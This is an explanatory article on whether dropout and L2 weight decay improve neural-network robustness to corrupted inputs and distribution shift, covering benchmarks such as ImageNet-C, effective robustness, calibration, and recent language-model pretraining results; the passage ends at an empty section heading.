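# Dropout and L2 weight decay as baselines for robustness to corrupted inputs and distribution shift

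## What are dropout and L2 weight decay, and what counts as corrupted or shifted data?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's answers on a set of labelled examples closer to the correct ones. A large network can usually fit those examples almost perfectly and still do worse on new ones, because it has partly fitted patterns that occur in the sample only by chance. This is called overfitting, and a regulariser is a change to training that aims to reduce it.

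Dropout and L2 weight decay are two standard regularisers. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and dropout switches off random units during training. Both are used to reduce overfitting, which is a problem even when new examples come from the same source as the training data. Whether they also help when inputs are blurred, drawn in another style, or missing their usual background depends largely on what counts as help.

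### Shrinking the weights

Write L(w) for the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on its training examples when its weights are w. An L2 penalty adds to it a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

L(w) + (λ/2) Σ wᵢ²

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves the weights a short way against the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far. Since the gradient of the penalty is simply λw, each step becomes

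w ← w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

The right-hand side is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one and then takes the same step as before. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the factor is 0.99999. Over 100,000 steps, this would shrink a weight to about 37% of its starting size if the loss gradient didn't change it. A weight stays large only if gradients from the data keep offsetting the decay.

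Under plain gradient descent, the penalty and the decay are therefore the same method. But *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) points out that the equivalent penalty coefficient λ is the decay rate divided by the learning rate η, so anyone who changes η also has to change λ to keep the same shrinkage.

Adam, a popular training procedure, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. With an L2 penalty, it divides the shrinkage too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under true weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately, at the same rate for every weight. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the L2 penalty and weight decay are also not equivalent for gradient descent with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous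 ones. Software libraries have often called both methods "weight decay", so a paper's wording alone may not settle which method was used.

### Dropping units at random

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout in a simple form. Each time the network saw a training example, every hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) had a one-in-two chance of sitting out. In general, with dropout rate p, a unit whose output would have been h passes on

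h̃ = m · h / (1 − p)

where the mask m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, drawn afresh for each unit and each example. At test time the mask is off and the unit passes on h.

Suppose a unit's output on some image is 3, and p = 0.5. On about half the presentations of that image the unit passes on 0, and on the other half it passes on 3 / 0.5 = 6. The average is 3, the same value the next layer receives at test time. Without the division, the average in training would be 1.5, and later units would receive inputs twice as large at test time as in training. The division corrects only the average. Each presentation is still off by 3 in one direction or the other, so at this dropout rate the noise is as large as the signal.

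The 2012 version made the correction at the other end, by halving the outgoing weights at test time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, note that the two schemes are equivalent once the learning rate and the starting weights are scaled to match. (Their p is the probability of keeping a unit, so their 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2.)

The original argument is that dropout reduces overfitting by discouraging co-adaptation. In an ordinary network, a unit can become useful only in combination with several specific others whose mistakes it corrects, and such combinations tend to fit the training examples but not new data. With dropout, those other units may be missing, so each unit has to detect something useful by itself. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with conspiracies: ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one plot that needs fifty, especially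 when conditions change. The point about changing conditions is close to a claim about shifted data, but they test dropout mostly on ordinary test sets, and the analogy is not a substitute for experiments on shifted data.

They also explain dropout as a way of averaging many smaller networks. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ smaller networks, one for each pattern of missing units, and each training example updates one of them. Because the smaller networks share weights, a single pass through the full network at test time approximates the average of their predictions. The approximation is decent, since on handwritten digits they had to sample and average about 50 of the smaller networks per image to match the single pass.

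### Why these two serve as baselines

A paper that proposes a new way to make networks robust has to show that its method beats a baseline, and dropout and weight decay are the obvious candidates. They add little computation. At each step, weight decay requires one extra multiplication per weight, and dropout requires a random mask. Neither requires any knowledge of the corruption or shift to come, and neither is tied to one kind of data. Srivastava and colleagues tested dropout on images, speech, text and genetic data.

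PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, provides a ready-made dropout layer with a default rate of 0.5 (*Dropout*), and its AdamW optimiser sets weight decay to 0.01 unless the user chooses otherwise (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) counts an L2 penalty among the default settings of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and dropout among those of BERT, a standard language network, so a "plain" network in a robustness paper is often already regularised.

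Dropout adds little computation per step, but Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a dropout network typically takes two to three times as long to train. The quality of a baseline also depends on its settings, and the label "L2" can cover very different penalties. The default penalty coefficient for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, whereas Sagawa and colleagues went up to 1.0 in one of their experiments, ten thousand times as much.

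### Corrupted and shifted data

Clean data are unaltered test data from the same distribution as the training data. Any departure from that distribution is a distribution shift. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) sorts shifts by whether the change is in the inputs (covariate shift), the frequencies of the answers (label shift), or the relation between inputs and answers (concept shift). In a covariate shift, the right answer for each input stays the same, but the test data include kinds of input that were rare or absent in training.

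Input corruption is the simplest case. Adding artificial fog to a photograph of a dog makes the picture worse, but it still shows a dog. Nobody designs the fog for a particular network, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the small change that does the most damage to one given network. Robustness to corruption therefore concerns a network's average performance rather than its worst-case performance under attack.

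In a domain shift, the source of the data changes but the set of possible answers stays the same. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images of seven categories (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network might be trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. A pencil sketch of a giraffe has no colour or fur texture, and because it wasn't made by degrading a photograph, there is no original to compare it with, as there is when fog is added to a clear photograph of a dog.

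Spurious cues raise a different difficulty, because each test image may look familiar. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that has learned to recognise water rather than birds will do well on most of the training set but fail on a duck in a field. The background is a spurious cue because it predicts the answer in the training data but stops predicting it once the mixture of birds and backgrounds changes.

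### How ImageNet-C works

For corruption the usual yardstick is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
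- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital effects: changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. The corruptions should be new to the networks being tested, so the rules discourage training on them but allow training with other distortions and ordinary cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark made from small images in ten categories.

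Some corruptions are harder than others, and the score allows for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an early image network. For a network f and a corruption c, with E for the error rate and s for the severity,

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

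Suppose a network's error rates under fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% at the five severities, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 250 and 350, so the network's corruption error is 71%, well below AlexNet's 100%. Suppose also that on clean images the network errs 20% of the time and AlexNet 40%. Subtracting these clean error rates shows that fog adds the same 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points to both networks' error. The relative corruption error, which is the ratio of the summed increases, is therefore 100%. The new network does better in fog only because it is more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks, where mCE fell steadily from AlexNet to ResNet while the relative measure hardly improved.

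The benchmark is also less suited to testing recent models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that noise, blur and compression are common in the huge image collections these models learn from, so a good score may reflect exposure to such corruptions rather than robustness. The corruptions are still mostly new to a network trained only on ImageNet, which is the usual case in comparisons of regularisers.

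### Accuracy, the gap and effective robustness

The reasoning in the fog example applies to any regulariser. Here are five networks with invented accuracies, in per cent. The fifth column is based on the assumption that, among ordinary networks, each extra point of clean accuracy adds one point on the shifted data.

| Network | Clean | Shifted | Gap | Shifted accuracy expected from clean | Effective robustness |
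|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Regulariser A | 84 | 64 | 20 | 64 | 0 |
| Regulariser B | 86 | 63 | 23 | 66 | −3 |
| Regulariser C | 80 | 63 | 17 | 60 | +3 |
| Regulariser D | 74 | 57 | 17 | 54 | +3 |

Only C improves accuracy more on shifted data than on clean data. A leaves the gap between clean and shifted accuracy unchanged, and B widens it. If a paper reported only shifted accuracy, all three would appear to improve robustness, with A ranked first and B and C tied.

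Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the last column effective robustness. They define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on clean data, acc₂ accuracy on shifted data, and β the shifted accuracy that one would expect of an ordinary model with that clean accuracy. They estimated β by fitting a line, on a transformed scale, through 78 models trained without any special measures for robustness, which on several natural shifts lie close to such a line. The gap alone is a rougher guide. If the line rises by more than one point per point, a more accurate network will show a smaller gap for no reason except its accuracy. But a study that compares three or four training methods has no line to fit, and then the gap may be the best there is.

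Effective robustness alone can mislead, because network D has the same effective robustness as C but is less accurate than the unregularised network on both kinds of data. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which is −3 for D. They expect a useful method to have positive values on both measures.

### Trustworthy confidence

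A classifier usually gives a confidence along with its answer, a number between 0 and 1. It is calibrated if these numbers can be taken at face value: of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual summary of how far a network falls short is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting the answers into bins by confidence:

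ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within that bin.

Suppose a network classifies 100 clean images, 60 with an average confidence of 0.95 and 40 with an average of 0.65. If 51 of the first group are right (85%) and 26 of the second (65%), the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. If adding fog to the images leaves the confidences the same but reduces the number of right answers to 39 (65%) and 18 (45%), the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26. If confidence had instead fallen to match accuracy in each group, the ECE would be zero despite the same loss of accuracy, so accuracy and calibration under shift need to be measured separately.

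A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores either. The network was right on 77% of the clean images. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.77, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used those scores to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

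## How much do they improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and do large models still use them?

A network that is more accurate on clean data is usually also more accurate on shifted data, so part of any regulariser's value for robustness comes from its effect on clean accuracy. For weight decay and dropout, this effect depends heavily on the rest of the training setup. Both reduced errors in the early experiments, and dropout often reduced them a lot. Image networks can get much of the same benefit from data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored or shifted photographs. Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining but have kept weight decay. Since 2025, several groups have found that much stronger decay helps when text is scarce.

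### The 1991 case for weight decay

In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), Krogh and Hertz set out to explain why weight decay could help, as simulations had already shown. They began with the simplest network, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and assumed that the correct answers came from a "teacher" network of the same kind. Training then means recovering the teacher's weights from examples.

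When there are fewer training examples than inputs, the examples can't determine all of the weights. Changing the weights in some directions doesn't affect the model's output on any training example, so the loss gradient along those directions is zero and the weights' components there keep their starting values. Weight decay shrinks these leftover components towards zero. Training therefore ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, which Krogh and Hertz state is the best choice on average. The data don't determine whether a leftover component should be positive or negative, so zero is the safest guess.

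Weight decay also helps when some training answers are wrong. Let σ² be the variance of the errors in the answers, u the teacher's weight along some direction, and a a measure of how much the training inputs vary along it. After long training with decay λ, the expected squared error in the learned weight is

(λ²u² + aσ²) / (λ + a)²

The first term is the error from shrinking a correct weight, and the second is the error from fitting errors in the answers. The best λ is σ²/u², so decay should be stronger when the answers are noisier. It doesn't depend on a, so one setting can work for both well-covered and poorly covered directions, provided the teacher's weights are of similar size.

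If u = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the best λ is 0.2, and nearly all of the gain from weight decay comes from directions in which the training inputs vary little. Decay cuts the expected error from 2 to 0.67 in a direction with a = 0.1, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 in one with a = 2.

The argument is weaker for real networks. Krogh and Hertz extended it by treating a nonlinear network as roughly linear near a good solution, but they conceded that nobody can prove in general that the smallest solution is best, and appealed to Ockham's razor instead. They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English words, using a network with about 8,400 weights. They trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on the test words, but it lowered the share of wrong speech sounds by less. Decay coefficients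 of 0.00005, 0.00008 and 0.0001 gave nearly the same curves.

### Dropout on images, speech and text

Dropout helped to overturn Krogh and Hertz's view that one shouldn't expect good results from a network with more weights than training examples. Srivastava and colleagues used dropout to train a network with more than 65 million weights on the 60,000 handwritten training digits of the MNIST dataset, and it misread only 0.95% of the test digits.

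They also compared networks with and without dropout on a range of tasks. These are their test error rates, in per cent:

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.60 | 1.35 | 16% |
| Street View house numbers | 3.95 | 2.55 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 14.98 | 12.61 | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 43.48 | 37.20 | 14% |
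| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 23.4 | 21.8 | 7% |
| Reuters (topics of news articles) | 31.05 | 29.62 | 5% |

Dropout helped in all six comparisons, though much less on text than on images. Some of the comparisons don't isolate its effect. The MNIST baseline, for example, comes from a 2003 paper and has two layers of 800 units, whereas the dropout network has three layers of 1,024. The ImageNet comparison is even less controlled, because the baseline methods weren't neural networks. Error fell from about 26% to 16%, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the five best guesses, but dropout's share of that gain is unknown.

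A fairer test used a single architecture on MNIST and tuned each regulariser on held-out data. The error rate on the 10,000 test digits was 1.62% with an L2 penalty and 1.25% with both dropout and an L2 penalty. Keeping dropout but replacing the L2 penalty with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced the error to 1.05%. The comparison did not include an unregularised network, so it shows that adding dropout to an L2 penalty helps, but not how much the penalty helps on its own.

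Srivastava and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With 100 or 500 training digits, dropout gave no improvement, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise. With more data, the gain grew and then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. Dropout therefore helps most when the dataset is small for the network but too large for it to memorise.

### Augmentation as a substitute

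Srivastava and colleagues used no data augmentation in their CIFAR experiments, apart from dropout on the input pixels. For most later image networks, researchers combined augmentation with dropout and weight decay, assuming that each helped. Hernández-García and König (2018) tested that assumption in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* by removing the two regularisers.

They used three well-known image architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained each network either with weight decay and dropout, at the strengths that its original designers had chosen, or with neither. They crossed this with three levels of augmentation. The light version only mirrored the images and shifted them by up to 10%. The heavier one also rescaled, rotated and skewed them and changed their contrast and brightness. The table gives the average relative improvement in accuracy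 over a network with no regulariser and no augmentation, in per cent:

| Augmentation | Neither regulariser | Weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (the baseline) | 3.02 |
| Light | 8.46 | 7.88 |
| Heavier | 8.68 | 7.92 |

The two regularisers improved accuracy without data augmentation but added nothing on average with it. In the usual set-up, with light augmentation, removing both raised accuracy in four of the eight combinations of network and dataset. If anything, the 3.02% figure overstates the regularisers' benefit, because Hernández-García and König left out one case, a residual network on ImageNet, where they reduced accuracy by 6.22%.

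Hernández-García and König explain this by arguing that weight decay and dropout act approximately like adding random noise to the training examples, which is a very crude form of augmentation. Mirroring a photograph of a dog teaches the network something true about dogs, because a camera could have taken the mirrored picture, whereas random noise adds no such information. They therefore advise researchers to reverse the usual practice by making augmentation the standard tool and weight decay and dropout optional.

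The averages in the two columns differ by less than one point, while results varied by several points from case to case, so the regularisers look unnecessary here rather than harmful. The experiment always removed both together, so it can't show whether one of them was still useful.

Two further tests changed the amount of training data or the network's depth while keeping the settings fixed. With half the data and no augmentation, networks with the regularisers kept 83% of the accuracy they had reached with all the data, whereas networks without them kept 88%. With a tenth of the data and light augmentation, the figures were 61% and 68%. The second test changed the depth of one network from 12 layers to 9 or 15. With the regularisers, accuracy fell sharply at either depth. Without them, the deeper network was slightly more accurate than the original, and the shallower one was in most cases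 slightly less accurate.

Hernández-García and König take these results as evidence that regularisers adapt poorly. But they kept the strengths that suited the full dataset and the original depth, and anyone working with a tenth of the data would retune them. Srivastava and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for dropout on MNIST, where a single dropout rate improved networks with two to four hidden layers and various widths. Together, the findings suggest that a regulariser's best strength can depend on the network and the data. A robustness comparison that uses the weight decay and dropout rate from another set-up may therefore be testing a poorly tuned baseline.

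### When there is no obvious augmentation

Photographs are much easier to alter without changing their meaning than rows in a table of bank customers. Boosted trees usually perform best on tabular data. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Kadra, Lindauer and colleagues, in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets* (2021), tested whether a plain neural network could match boosted trees through better regularisation alone.

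"Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets" tested a network with nine layers of 512 units each on 40 datasets with between 452 and 416,188 rows. The architecture stayed fixed, but for each dataset an automatic search chose a combination from 13 techniques, including weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, several ways of averaging networks, and augmentations that mix or blank out parts of rows. The resulting networks beat a tuned XGBoost, a standard version of boosted trees, on 26 datasets, lost on 12 and tied on two. They beat the same network without regularisation on 35 datasets and lost on five.

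That is good evidence for regularisation in general but weaker evidence for the two standard methods. The search selected weight decay for 57.5% of the datasets and dropout for 35%. Each technique could be switched on or off, so even one with no effect on accuracy might be selected about half the time.

The results for dropout alone are more informative. Kadra and colleagues tuned dropout separately for each of 40 tabular datasets and compared it with the unregularised network. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Dropout raised this score on 30 datasets and lowered it on eight. The median gain was only about 0.8 percentage points, though on one dataset with many categories the score rose from 16.8% to 24.0%. The full combination of regularisation techniques beat dropout alone on 30 datasets. Each result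 comes from a single split into training and test data, so the count across datasets is more reliable than any individual result.

### What weight decay does in a normalised network

The usual explanation of weight decay, that smaller weights make a simpler function, is wrong for most layers in many modern networks because of normalisation. Batch normalisation takes a unit's input, subtracts its average over the current batch of training examples, and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights leading into the unit double, the input and its standard deviation both double, so the result is unchanged.

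For such weights, f(cw) = f(w) for every positive c, so an L2 penalty can shrink them by any factor without changing the network's output. The penalty still affects training, and a short derivation shows how.

The loss depends on w only through f, so L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), or

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w) / c

Larger weights therefore have smaller gradients. Now write w as its length ‖w‖ times its direction ŵ. Only the direction matters to the network. The gradient at w is ∇L(ŵ)/‖w‖, and it is perpendicular to w, because moving along w leaves the loss unchanged. A step with learning rate η therefore moves the weights sideways by η∇L(ŵ)/‖w‖. To find the change in direction, divide by the length once more:

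Δŵ ≈ −(η / ‖w‖²) ∇L(ŵ)

The effective step size is η/‖w‖². With η = 0.1, weights of length 10 give an effective step size of 0.001, and weights of length 5 give 0.004. Halving the weights therefore quadruples the effective step size without changing the function the network computes.

Without weight decay, every sideways step makes the weights a little longer, so the effective step size keeps falling. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the shrinkage balances this growth. If g is the length of ∇L(ŵ), the squared length of the weights grows by η²g²/‖w‖² per step and shrinks by about 2ηλ‖w‖². Setting the two equal gives an effective step size of √(2ηλ)/g, so the direction of the weights turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is roughly a quarter of a degree, and making λ four times as large doubles it.

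In these layers, weight decay controls the learning rate, which complicates experiments that remove it. Two of the three architectures in Hernández-García and König's study normally contain batch normalisation, and the study kept the original learning rates, so removing weight decay probably also changed how fast those networks learned. This role also weakens any argument that weight decay should make a network robust by keeping its function smooth, though the argument can still hold for layers not followed by normalisation, which usually include the last one.

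### Dropout before batch normalisation

Dropout and batch normalisation can also interfere with each other. Batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics during training and stored averages from training at test time. This works only if a unit's output varies about as much at test time as in training, and dropout makes the amount of variation differ between the two.

Suppose that a unit's output h has mean μ and variance s² across the examples. With dropout rate p, the scaled output keeps the mean μ, but its variance becomes

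(s² + μ²) / (1 − p) − μ²

For an activation with mean μ = 1 and variance s² = 1, dropout with p = 0.5 raises the variance to 3 during training. At test time dropout is off, so the variance is 1. A batch normalisation layer directly after the dropout still divides by √3, the standard deviation stored from training, so its outputs spread only 58% as widely as those the later layers were trained on. Xiang Li and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2018.

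The mismatch arises even on clean data. A simple way to avoid it is to place dropout after the last batch normalisation layer. Layer normalisation, common in language models, doesn't have the problem in this form because it computes its statistics separately for each example, in both training and testing.

### Language models that see each text once

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three influential models from 2018 to 2020, all used a dropout rate of 0.1 during this stage. The papers for later open models such as LLaMA report no dropout.

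Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether language models should be pretrained without dropout. They pretrained BERT-base, which predicts missing words, and the 160-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, which predict the next word. They compared training without dropout to training with dropout rates of up to 0.3. They also tested "early dropout", which earlier work had recommended to reduce underfitting, by using dropout for only the first 35% of training.

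The models without dropout did better on every measure, including predicting held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage, though only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also hurt performance, and higher rates hurt it more.

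The likely reason is that these models had little chance to overfit. A network overfits when it trains repeatedly on the same examples and learns details specific to them. In a single pass through the data (one "epoch"), each piece of text is new to the model, so the training loss is already close to a test of generalisation. Dropout then adds noise to training without preventing any overfitting. Liu and colleagues tested models only up to 1.4 billion parameters, but larger models trained on fresh text also have little chance to overfit.

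Developers still use weight decay when pretraining large models, typically at a value of 0.1 copied from GPT-3. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that a value of 1.0 did worse than 0.1 at every compute budget when the model saw each text only once.

### Language models that see the same text many times

The supply of good text grows more slowly than the computing power available for training, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. This makes overfitting a problem again, which gives developers a reason to use regularisation.

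In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the model worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes and the learning rate.

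They then tuned weight decay too. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, with eight or sixteen passes over the data. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to this value times the learning rate. At its peak learning rate of 0.001, the largest model's weights therefore shrank by 0.32% per step, compared with 0.01% at the usual setting. With weight decay tuned, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

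Lovelace and colleagues measured the effect across hundreds of smaller runs, with up to 16 passes. They described the loss on held-out text with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens, and R the number of passes after the first. The first three terms stand for the unpredictability of language, the cost of too small a model and the cost of too little training. The last term is the price of repetition, and P sets how steep it is. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. For a model with 600 million parameters and eight passes over 200 million tokens, R is 7 and N/U is 3, so the penalty is 21P. Stronger decay would reduce it to about a third of that.

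Whether this benefit outweighs the harm strong decay does in a single pass depends on how much computation developers have relative to their text. Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 250 million distinct tokens with a fairly large compute budget, choosing the best model size and number of passes for each decay value. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better, was 20.3 with strong decay and 23.1 with the standard value. With twice as much text and the same budget, strong decay had no advantage, with a perplexity of 18.8 compared with 18.5 for the standard value.

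Small batches, like weight decay, can slow memorisation. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each weight update. Small batches give noisier gradients, and for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens, the best batch size was 64 sequences rather than the usual 512 or more. At that batch size, a weight decay of 0.3 was best from the first pass to the last. Tuning the decay mattered mainly for large batches or when text was even scarcer. Small batches seem to provide some of the regularisation that would otherwise come from weight decay, much as augmentation does for images.

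A poorly tuned weight-decay baseline can make another method look better than it is. Several groups had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly masked words, beat ordinary next-word models when data are limited. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. At a weight decay of 0.1, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. With much stronger decay, and with the learning rate and number of passes through the data also tuned, the ordinary model reached 3.42. The diffusion model reached 3.48 with the same decay. The losses aren't exactly comparable because the diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound, but its apparent advantage had come largely from the baseline's poor regularisation.

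Random masking had some value of its own. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on masked copies of the text as well as the originals, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.347 to 3.317, with strong weight decay already in use. Masking words is similar to applying dropout to the inputs, so this kind of noise can still help when a model reads the same text repeatedly. There is less direct evidence on ordinary dropout in this setting. *No Train No Gain* (2023) refers to its known benefits on repeated data, and *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) only suggests a dropout rate that is zero in the first pass and rises with each later one.

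### Optimisation and low rank

Weight decay may also have outlasted dropout partly because it can make the training loss itself easier to minimise. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent with weight decay comes close to the lowest possible training loss for a broad class of networks. The proof requires a squared-error loss, a small enough learning rate and some conditions on the network. Plain gradient descent has no such general guarantee. A low training loss doesn't ensure good test accuracy, but the result suggests that weight decay does more than limit how closely a network fits the data.

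L2 weight decay also pushes a layer towards low rank, meaning that the layer responds to only a few independent combinations of its inputs. This happens when two sets of weights multiply each other. Suppose that a signal passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so that only the product m = ab matters. For a given m, the L2 penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a and b are equal in size, and it then equals |m|. For m = 0.01 the penalty is 0.01, whereas an L2 penalty on m itself would be ½m² = 0.00005.

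The difference matters most for weak connections. A squared penalty pulls less as m approaches zero, but a penalty on |m| keeps pulling with the same strength, so a connection that does little to reduce the loss disappears. The same holds for the product of two consecutive weight matrices, with its singular values (the amounts by which it stretches each independent direction) in place of m. Weight decay then removes the weakest directions, which lowers the product's rank.

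The derivation applies only loosely to real networks, which have nonlinear steps between most layers. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracks singular values through training and connects their behaviour with memorisation and regularisation. Lowering rank by removing a weak direction improves accuracy if that direction encoded a chance pattern in the training sample, but reduces it if the direction encoded a rare but useful feature.

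### When each still improves clean accuracy

Both regularisers are most likely to help when a network would otherwise memorise its training data. This happens when the dataset is small relative to the network, when training passes over it many times, and when data augmentation is weak or unavailable. Tabular data and fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset) often meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues used dropout during fine-tuning even for the models they had pretrained without it.

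When none of these conditions holds, dropout tends to reduce accuracy, as it did in single-pass pretraining. Moderate weight decay remains a sensible default, partly because it also controls the effective step size, and Min found a weight decay of 0.3 best even after one pass. An image network trained with good augmentation is an intermediate case, where adding both will most likely improve clean accuracy very little, if at all.

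## Which shifts does an L2 penalty protect against, and which does it make worse?

An L2 penalty makes a linear model's output less sensitive to its inputs. This helps when a shift adds variation unrelated to the answer, such as sensor noise, but hurts when the answer depends more strongly on the inputs than it did in training. Both effects follow from short calculations for linear models. The theory for deep networks gives only loose guarantees, and few experiments have varied the strength of weight decay and measured accuracy on corrupted data.

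### Random noise on the inputs

A linear model predicts an answer y with the weighted sum w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose that at test time each input xᵢ picks up independent random noise ξᵢ with mean zero and variance σ². The prediction then changes by w·ξ, and the expected squared error is

E(w·x + w·ξ − y)² = E(w·x − y)² + 2E[(w·x − y)(w·ξ)] + E(w·ξ)²

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero whatever x and y are. The last term is σ²Σwᵢ², or σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. So

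E(w·x + w·ξ − y)² = E(w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

In linear regression, training on infinitely many copies of the examples with independent, zero-mean noise added to each input feature gives the same weights as training on the originals with an L2 penalty. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², the matching coefficient is λ = σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise.

The penalty also spreads weight across redundant inputs, which reduces the effect of independent noise in them. Suppose two inputs always have the same value in training. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions on every training example, but the L2 penalty is smaller for the second pair because its squared weights sum to 0.5 rather than 1. If each input picks up independent noise with variance σ² at test time, the noise variance in the prediction is σ² with the first pair and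 0.25σ² + 0.25σ² = 0.5σ² with the second. With k identical inputs, spreading the weight evenly cuts the noise variance to 1/k of what it would be with all the weight on one input.

This benefit depends on the noise being independent between inputs. If the same disturbance affects both inputs, both settings pass on its full variance. For example, brightening an image by adding c to every pixel moves the output by c times the sum of the weights, and that sum is 1 for both settings. Spreading the weight therefore helps against independent pixel noise but not against a uniform change in brightness.

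### From linear models to networks

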